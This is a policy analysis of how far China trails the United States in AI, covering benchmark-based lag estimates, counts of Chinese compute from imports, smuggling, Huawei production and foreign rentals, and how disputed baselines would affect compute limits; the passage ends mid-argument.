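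One widely quoted estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute, has evaluated two Chinese models: DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published an estimate of the lag for cyber tasks only, reported in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). DeepSeek gave its own view of V4 in a technical paper, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

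Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index gives one, Bloomberg Intelligence gives another in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and a third appears in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes a figure from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adjusts the public estimates for models that companies have not released. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a newer comparison by Epoch.

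| Who made the estimate | When | What they compared | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best models of each country on the ECI | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| David Sacks | Undated | No measure given | 6–9 months |
| Stanford AI Index | 2026 | Users' preference votes | 2.7%, "effectively closed" |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4, in its own judgement | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months |
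| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Downloadable models, cyber tasks only | 4–7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | July 2026 | Model performance | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Model performance | About 3% |
| Epoch, as reported by Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
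| ChinaTalk | Late 2026 | Public estimates, adjusted for unreleased models | About 9 months |

### What a gap of 2.7% means

The percentages make the gap look tiny, but they do not measure the same thing as the months. Stanford's index uses ratings from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. On a rating scale of this kind, the chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model depends on the difference $d$ between the two ratings:

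$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Suppose the best American model has a rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese one 1,460. The gap is 2.7%, and voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. If the website added 1,000 to every rating, voters' preferences would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The percentage depends on where the scale starts, so comparing it with a percentage from a different test makes no sense.

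Votes also measure different qualities from tests with right answers. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Arena's voters ranked above Opus 4.8, the flagship of the American company Anthropic until the month before. Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how well models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Both results can be right, because voters' preference for a model's answers doesn't measure its ability to break into a computer.

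### Turning points into months

Epoch's index allows a more careful calculation. Its table gives GPT-5.2, which the American company OpenAI released in December 2025, a score of 152.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the same month, a score of 144.6. The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year, so the difference of 7.4 points is worth

$$\frac{152.0 - 144.6}{15} \times 12 \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

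The scores are themselves estimates. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 148.8 to 157.2, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 141.0 to 147.2. The nearest ends of these intervals are 1.6 points apart, or about one month, and the farthest ends are 16.2 points apart, or thirteen months. Pairing the extremes overstates the uncertainty, because it assumes that Epoch scored one model much too high and the other much too low. If the two errors are independent, the usual method of taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of roughly three to eleven months. An error that raises or lowers both scores, such as one caused by a badly chosen benchmark, would partly cancel out in the gap between them.

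The estimated gap also depends on which models are compared. Neither of these two had its country's highest score at the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the American models with 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max led the Chinese models with 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points, or seven months.

The number of months that a point represents also varies. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and by four months. (Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.) At 15 points a year, 8 points would be more than six months. Companies release models at irregular intervals and some are much better than the last, so a lag counted between release dates won't match one calculated from an average pace. When the pace increases, each month of lag also represents more progress. In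 *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put that model at least four months behind and probably six, which was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

So the gap may shrink in months while it stays the same in points. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology policy group SCSP, tracks the gap in points. From a rough reading of a chart of Epoch's index, the group puts it at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. It also gives later scores of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. The gap was narrowest just after DeepSeek released R1, the model that caused a panic on the American stock market.

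An estimate made on the day a Chinese model is released will usually measure the lag when it is near its shortest. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, but by September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Four American companies had released better models in the meantime. By late November the leading American model had 65 points on that index and the leading Chinese one had 47. Part of that difference came from tests that Artificial Analysis had just added, on which Chinese models did somewhat worse.

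### What CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model with capability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

Its analysts then find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They report capability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

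On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. But DeepSeek acknowledged in the report that it was three to six months behind, so its estimate differs from CAISI's by perhaps two to five months.

CAISI's results on individual tests show where the difference comes from:

| Percentage of tasks solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
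|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics contest (PUMaC) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Fixing faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Moving a program to another language (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Computer security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

CAISI keeps PortBench private, and only a few outsiders may have seen the version of ARC-AGI-2 that it used. V4 may do worse on these tests because they are free of contamination, which occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. But contamination cannot fully explain the results, because V4 also did badly on the security challenges, which are public. Difficulty probably matters as much. All three models scored 95% or more on the mathematics contest, so it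 could not have revealed a gap between them. A developer can therefore seem close to the leaders, without cheating, by reporting mostly easy tests.

CAISI repeated DeepSeek's science test and got the same result, which suggests that DeepSeek reported its scores honestly. The two sides disagree about which tests should count, much as the rival missile booklets differed in which weapons they counted. CAISI has the better case, because it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. Weighting the five fields equally is still a judgement, and a lag calculated from mathematics alone would be close to zero.

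The next two Chinese releases prompted the same argument. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 42% and Opus 4.8 at 61%, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, compared the 35 results Moonshot published for Kimi K3 with those of American models. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis also ranked Kimi K3 above Opus 4.8, so Moonshot's claim had more outside support than Z.ai's, but even Moonshot's own results put Kimi K3 behind the best American model.

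### Hackers' tools

UK AISI's figure of four to seven months compares open-weight models with closed ones, but it approximates the gap between China and the United States because the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were Chinese. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 most resembled Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and CAISI also matched it with Opus 4.6. Their agreement is good evidence, but the two institutes work together, so their findings may not be fully independent.

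Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. An Indian technology executive told NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* that what took ten months now took four, and that soon there would be no gap. If he was using UK AISI's figures, he compared the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one, whereas the middle of the range fell from 8 months to 5.5. He also extended a short trend in a straight line, as American analysts did with Soviet bomber production in 1956.

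The joint test of Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026, showed that Chinese models had improved but still trailed the best American ones. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. The institutes tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off. This is the right way to compare capabilities, but it makes the gap larger than members of the public would find, because the public versions of the American models may refuse such work, while Kimi K3 attempted it despite its safeguards.

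In November 2026, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead over Chinese models "no longer holds" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their main evidence came from an American AI company, which had judged in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattack tools. Five months before that, Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release as too dangerous.

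Five months is only slightly less than six, so this does not show that the lead has collapsed. The committees' argument about who can use the models was stronger. Anthropic could choose who had access to Mythos Preview, but anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. For defenders against hackers, when a dangerous ability becomes freely available may matter more than when a Chinese company first has it.

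### Models that outsiders have not seen

Nearly all these estimates count from a model's release, but a company has a model before it releases it. If American companies hold their models back for a time $h_{US}$ and Chinese companies for a time $h_{CN}$, then

$$\text{true lag} = \text{public lag} + h_{US} - h_{CN}$$

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equal one in September and releases it in October. The public lag is six months, but the true lag is eight. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average lag of seven, on the belief that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Increasing the estimate is plausible, but the two months is a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check.

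Even the release date can be unclear. Epoch's table has two dates for OpenAI's o3 model, 20 December 2024 for publication and 16 April 2025 for the release of the version it tested. Alibaba reached a similar level, about 145 points, on 25 July 2025 with a version of Qwen3, and o3 was the first American model in the table to have passed it. Alibaba was therefore either three months behind or seven. (Three months is less than the minimum lag Epoch reports, so Epoch presumably uses the earlier date or matches the models in another way.)

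The correction could also change on the Chinese side. According to the House committees, press reports suggest that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, $h_{CN}$ would rise, and China would appear to fall behind even though its companies were progressing as before. Testers would also lose an advantage of open-weight models, which CAISI downloads and runs on its own servers without the developer's help. Each government would then know something about its own strength that the other could not confirm, which is the situation Fearon described.

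### Copying and catching up

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have copied American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is a normal technique, and the complaint is about its large-scale use through false accounts. SCSP reports that Anthropic attributed to four Chinese firms at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. These are Anthropic's own counts, and no independent body has verified them. Several leading Chinese companies dispute that their progress depends on distillation.

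Copying by training a model on another's answers, known as distillation, makes the lag harder to interpret. A model trained this way may do better on familiar tests than in ordinary use, and thezvi suspects this is true of Kimi K3. The lag may also grow if American companies succeed in preventing copying. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes half of that gap. The institute had little evidence to calibrate the estimate. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, says in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* that distillation alone could not explain Kimi K3's results. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from copying.

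If much of China's progress comes from following American companies, a six-month lag does not mean that China could take the lead in six months. A company can learn from a rival's published methods and buy older training data cheaply, but only while the rival is ahead. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told the same audience that the gap might be widening.

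### Who benefits from which figure

Chinese developers want customers and investors to think that they are close behind. Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and plans another listing in Shanghai, and Moonshot told investors after the success of Kimi K3 that it planned to sell shares too. Yet DeepSeek admitted to a longer lag than its own choice of benchmarks implied, and Lin and Tang played down their companies' prospects. A Chinese company that claims to have caught up gives Washington a reason to tighten its export controls, so they may benefit from sounding modest, but they may simply have believed what they said.

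In the United States, people cite a small gap to support quite different policies. Sacks concluded from a lead of six to nine months that "every month counts", an argument against anything that slows American companies. The House committees cited a shrinking lead when they asked for American open-weight models and penalties for copying. According to thezvi, many of the people who say China has caught up want less regulation, and some want to sell China more chips.

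People who want AI development to slow down have reason to prefer a large gap, or one that depends on American help. Both 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk argue that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead, and the two months ChinaTalk adds to the gap support that argument. But both start from the same public estimates as everyone else, and most of their argument is about why the gap exists.

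CAISI is part of a government that restricts chip sales to China, and a long lag would suggest that the policy is working. But if that incentive were guiding its results, it would be odd for CAISI to have reported a lag of eight months in May and six in July, with only four for cyber tasks. During the missile gap dispute, the Army and Navy had an interest in a low estimate of Soviet missiles and came closest to the truth, so a sponsor's interest in an estimate doesn't make it wrong.

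### Ahead by months

Every estimate in the table puts the United States ahead, including those that describe the gap as nearly closed. Chinese models have led some rankings, such as Arena's for coding, but the top model on Epoch's index has always been American since 2023. Of the recent estimates given in months, most put the gap between about four and nine. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, judged Kimi K3 as good at coding as the best public models of early 2026. His judgment fits that range, though OpenAI competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

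Sources agree much less about whether the gap is growing. UK AISI and Bloomberg Intelligence both found in July 2026 that it had narrowed, and China Daily reported in October that it was at a record low. By late November, Tom's Hardware expected it to widen to as much as nine months, because the United States had closed off some of the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rented chips, and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

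## How much AI computing power does each country have?

Proposals to limit AI are most often based on compute, the computing power available to train and run models, because the lag between two countries' models is hard to turn into a limit. China's stock of compute is uncertain, even though compute comes from chips that have to be made, delivered and plugged in, which makes it look almost as easy to count as battleships. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed public estimate of that stock, gives a range whose top is nearly three times its bottom.

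To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. If a country has $n_i$ chips of type $i$, and each can do $s_i$ 8-bit operations per second, its stock is

$$\text{H100e} = \sum_i n_i \frac{s_i}{s_{H100}}$$

For example, China has bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were weakened to satisfy American export controls. Each does 15% as many operations per second as an H100, so together they count as about 224,000 H100 equivalents.

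### Bought and smuggled

ChinaTalk estimates that China had legally imported the equivalent of about 460,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Legal imports are the least uncertain part of China's stock because Nvidia and AMD report their sales, and Nvidia designed special models for China after October 2022. Most of the doubt concerns the older A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide.

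New American rules might have let Chinese companies import 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, according to Ostrovsky's *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (2026). That would have almost tripled the total, since an H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" and gave no number, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

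Smuggled chips are much harder to count. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that they supplied between 1% and 40% of the compute China had for training models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the alleged diversions it could find in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, made up almost 90% of that total. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell.

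The answer depends mostly on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch estimates that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the trade. If 200,000 H100e of the alleged total really reached China, the true figure would be 250,000 at the 80% detection rate and 2 million at the 10% rate. Epoch's central value of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. A single court case can also change the estimate. News of the Supermicro case raised the ChinaTalk model's figure for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

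Customs records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it doesn't show which chips the servers contained.

### How many chips does Huawei make?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had made another 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made more than three-quarters of this, and estimates of its output vary widely. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Nvidia told the US government that Huawei would sell 1 million, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The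 Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000.

Kessler's figure was probably too low, but he may have been counting something different. When engineers took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts in large numbers. If Kessler was counting only the chips that Chinese factories could make from start to finish, his number and Epoch's could both be roughly right.

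Epoch expects 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. The Wall Street Journal got the same number of chips from people familiar with Huawei's plans, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese news report. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, plans another 500,000 chips, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a House committee.

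Analysts disagree more about later years. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they used all their advanced capacity for them. Epoch expects Huawei to run short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, long before production reaches that level. Only about 240,000 of the 2026 chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had no other source, it would still be making only about 1 million H100e a year in 2028. During the missile gap, estimates of what Soviet factories could produce proved far too high. The memory shortage is a good reason to expect the same here, although the later Soviet build-up exceeded forecasts.

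### Chips that stay abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which American rules have generally allowed. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1,026,000 H100e this way, the highest of the four sources' estimates. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the ChinaTalk analysis, estimated a range for each known project, such as a cluster in Malaysia involving ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the American company Oracle, then added an allowance for unreported projects. He also asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese customers, but none would tell him.

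The table adds the four parts, using Epoch's estimate for smuggling and ChinaTalk's for the rest.

| China's compute at about the end of 2025, in thousands of H100e | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395 | 460 | 570 |
| Smuggled chips | 290 | 660 | 1,600 |
| Chinese production | 560 | 904 | 1,100 |
| **All chips in China** | 1,245 | 2,024 | 3,270 |
| Rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 |
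| **Total** | 1,845 | 3,050 | 5,070 |

Smuggled and rented chips account for nearly four-fifths of the gap between the low and high totals, with smuggling contributing slightly more. But there is less evidence on renting, because fewer court cases and customs records cover it. Adding up all the lows or all the highs also overstates the uncertainty, because it assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 2.4 to 4.3 million.

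Zakaria reached a total of 2.8 million using his own lower figure for smuggling. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino got the same number from the amount of work that Chinese AI systems do. He estimated that running models kept 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Allowing for idle time and adding 128,000 for training brought this to about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China had acquired were working at any moment, which gave 2.8 million. A share of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The two men compared results only after they had finished, but their agreement is weak evidence because it depends heavily on the 20% assumption.

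Chinese official figures are hard to compare with these estimates. A reader of Zakaria's article linked to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) An H100 does about two petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and one in 16-bit. The reader's summary doesn't specify which the official figure uses, so it could mean 800,000 H100e or 1.6 million. Hanso (2025) reports that an earlier national target, 300,000 petaflops in 2025, was in 32-bit arithmetic, at which AI chips are much slower. The 16-bit reading would be fairly close to the central estimate of 2 million for chips inside China, especially if officials left out some smuggled ones.

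### Whose compute is it?

The American stock is much larger and better documented. Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total, or about 14 million. A 10% error in that last figure would be 1.4 million H100e, more than twice the central estimate for all chips smuggled into China.

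China's share depends on whether analysts count chips by owner, location or user:

| Who made the estimate | What they counted | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, from company sales | Chips Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| Epoch, from customs and production data | Chips that ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China or rented by Chinese companies | About an eighth or slightly more |

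Epoch estimates that 72% of AI computing power is located in the United States. The investment research firm Bernstein puts China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14% of America's, according to UDN.

A chip that Oracle owns in Malaysia and rents to ByteDance counts as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. If the five American companies owned all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, they would have about seven times as much compute as there is in China, counting by owner. Counting those chips as Chinese instead would reduce the American lead to a little over four to one.

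Ownership is the easiest of these to trace, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) points out that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. About 9 million of the 20 million H100e are available for anyone to rent commercially, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The users of those chips can change whenever a contract ends or a government changes who may rent them. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access through data centres in third countries, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. If the rule works, China's compute could shrink considerably when measured by use but stay the same by the other two definitions.

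These estimates also go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of the AI chips it makes for Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is roughly as much as the central estimate for all the AI chips in China nine months earlier.

### What one H100e leaves out

The H100e measures how fast a chip can calculate under ideal conditions. To answer users' questions, though, a model spends much of its time reading from memory, so the speed of the memory may matter more. The H20 counts as 15% of an H100, but Zakaria thinks it is arguably the better chip for this work. Epoch compared Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei planned to start selling in late 2026:

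| What is compared | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit calculations per second, in petaflops | 13.5 | 2 | 6.75 times |
| Memory speed, in terabytes per second | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| Calculations per dollar | – | – | 3.4 times |
| Memory speed per dollar | – | – | None |

The comparisons per dollar assume that the Huawei chip costs $20,000 and the Nvidia chip $40,000. By these comparisons, China would look much closer to the United States under a limit that counted memory speed than under one that counted calculations. The choice of unit also affects how fast computing power appears to grow. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index that accounts for memory and networking, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. By the older measure, compute had grown 2.6 times.

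Large models need many chips working together, so computing power also depends on the connections between chips. Nvidia links 72 chips so that each can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei is preparing a system of 8,192 chips, but messages between distant chips share slower and possibly crowded links. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show how much this affects performance.

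Software can make an even bigger difference. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers, but even with their help DeepSeek could not complete the training and went back to Nvidia. The gap may since have narrowed. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

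Some chips in these totals are not in use. Zakaria's count does not subtract chips that have burnt out, and Nvidia won't repair smuggled ones. Epoch AI also notes that delivered chips may take time to install. Chips also need electricity, which is harder to find in the United States. Huawei's systems are less power-efficient than Nvidia's, but China generates more power, so the waste matters less there. A limit on megawatts would therefore favor the United States, whose companies get more computing from each megawatt. Their advantage would grow whenever Nvidia improved its chips faster than Huawei did.

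### What a satellite sees at Horinger

Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how hard it is to see what is happening inside a building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the site's construction through satellite images. Analysts watched workers clear the land in 2023 and put up the buildings, then looked for signs that the machines were on, such as vapour from cooling towers and the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in the images. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

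The size and type of the cooling equipment show roughly how much electricity the chips use. Epoch estimates 170 megawatts and converts this into 81,000 H100e, about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. To do so, Epoch had to infer from company statements and from the chips available in China that the buildings hold Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. It also assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, a figure reported for the whole district. If all the racks were full, the buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e.

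Chips are harder to count by satellite than Soviet submarines were, because submarines eventually had to leave their construction halls and chips stay indoors. Analysts cannot tell from satellite images whether chips came from Huawei or a smuggler, or whether the person using them is in Beijing or California, and they would probably miss a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen desert data centres, or about 3,200 per site. Satellites could find those sites, but investigators learned about the chips in other ways. For these reasons, and because China publishes little, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available data on Chinese systems as a lower bound.

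### Wide gap, narrow gap

Nvidia and the supporters of export controls give almost opposite accounts of China's chip supply. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which supports the controls, says Huawei could make a hundred times as many chips by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. If China can make so few chips, the controls hurt it a good deal. Supporters of the controls also have a reason to stress smuggling, because it shows that China needs American chips and that enforcement should be stricter.

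Nvidia argued that Huawei's production would "soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said there was no evidence of chip diversion, which Kessler contradicted. Both claims help Nvidia, since a ban achieves little if Huawei can replace the missing chips, and stricter checks would take time and lose Nvidia customers. So supporters of the controls have reason to estimate Chinese production low and smuggling high, and Nvidia has reason to do the opposite. These biases partly cancel out when the two figures are added together.

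Not every official fits the pattern. When Kessler gave his low figure for Huawei, he also warned Congress against "a false sense of security". Chan supports some controls but thinks they may narrow the gap in the long run by speeding up the growth of China's own chip industry.

Chinese sources mostly describe the chip shortage as temporary. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind and that the only real problem was making enough of them, according to UDN. Epoch thinks Huawei's chips are three to four years behind. In 2025 the White House put Chinese chips one to two years behind, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

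The historian Chris Miller told Ostrovsky that Beijing wants Washington to think China does not need American chips, and wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. A confident public estimate serves both aims. Chinese AI companies, however, may prefer to understate the compute they use, because a low figure makes their engineers look efficient and draws less attention to where the chips came from. Corvino suspected this and raised DeepSeek's published figure for one training run by 50%.

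None of these sources claims that China has as much compute as the United States, but they disagree about how large the American lead is and how long it will last. The US government has not established all the facts either. In November 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said the government would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

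## What would a wrong baseline do to an AI ratio or freeze?

Suppose the United States and China decide to limit compute, and both accept that the United States has 100 units. China declares 20. US intelligence agencies estimate 30, because they think Chinese companies also hold 10 units of undeclared smuggled chips. The real disagreement could be larger, since the highest public total for chips inside China is 2.6 times the lowest.

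The two governments would disagree about what each of the four rules required:

| Rule | What China thinks it must do | What Washington thinks China must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 5:1 | Stay at 20 | Remove 10 units |
| Freeze | Stay at 20 | Admit to another 10 units and stay at 30 |
| Cut of half | Go from 20 to 10 | Go from 30 to 15 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | Nothing, and it may grow fivefold | Nothing, and it may grow just over threefold |

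Under the ratio, China would believe it was complying from the first day, while Washington would see a violation of 10 units. But China's allowance would rise with the American total. Once the United States had 150 units, China could have 30, and the disputed chips would be legal. If the American stock grew 2.6 times a year, about as fast as the world's stock has grown recently, it would rise from 100 units to 150 in five months. The dispute would last longer if Washington thought smugglers were still adding to the hidden stock. The negotiators could also write the ratio as 10:3 to match the American estimate. If China had told the truth, Washington's overestimate would then allow it to buy 10 more units.

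Throughout a freeze, Washington would suspect China of hiding 10 units, and China would find it hard to prove otherwise. Still, the United States would be far ahead whichever figure was right.

An estimate that is good enough for a freeze may be much too rough for a large reduction, because hidden chips matter more after a deep cut. Suppose China has 30 units but declares only 20, the United States has 100, and each side scraps half of what it declared. China keeps 20 units and the United States keeps 50, so the American advantage is 2.5 to 1, when Washington had bargained for at least 3.3 to 1. If both sides cut by 80% instead, the United States would have 20 units and China 14.

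An equal ceiling can be set without a baseline. If China's stock also grew 2.6 times a year, it would reach 100 units in about 20 months starting from 20 units, or 15 months starting from 30, so the disputed data would change the date by only about five months. Washington would object much more to the equality, because American companies would have to stop building while China caught up. Export controls could slow China, but Beijing would have little reason to sign a ceiling that those controls kept it from reaching.

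### Why a correct chip count is not enough

Now suppose both governments agree that the totals are 100 and 20. The American advantage in what the chips can produce may still differ from 5:1. Developers keep finding better algorithms, meaning model designs and training methods that get the same result from less computing. If algorithms improve by a factor of $g$ each year, and one side's are $L$ months ahead, then

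$$\text{effective ratio} = \text{chip ratio} \times g^{L/12}$$

If algorithms improve threefold a year and the United States leads by seven months, its compute is worth about 1.9 times as much per chip. A ratio of 5:1 in chips then acts like 9.5:1. The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

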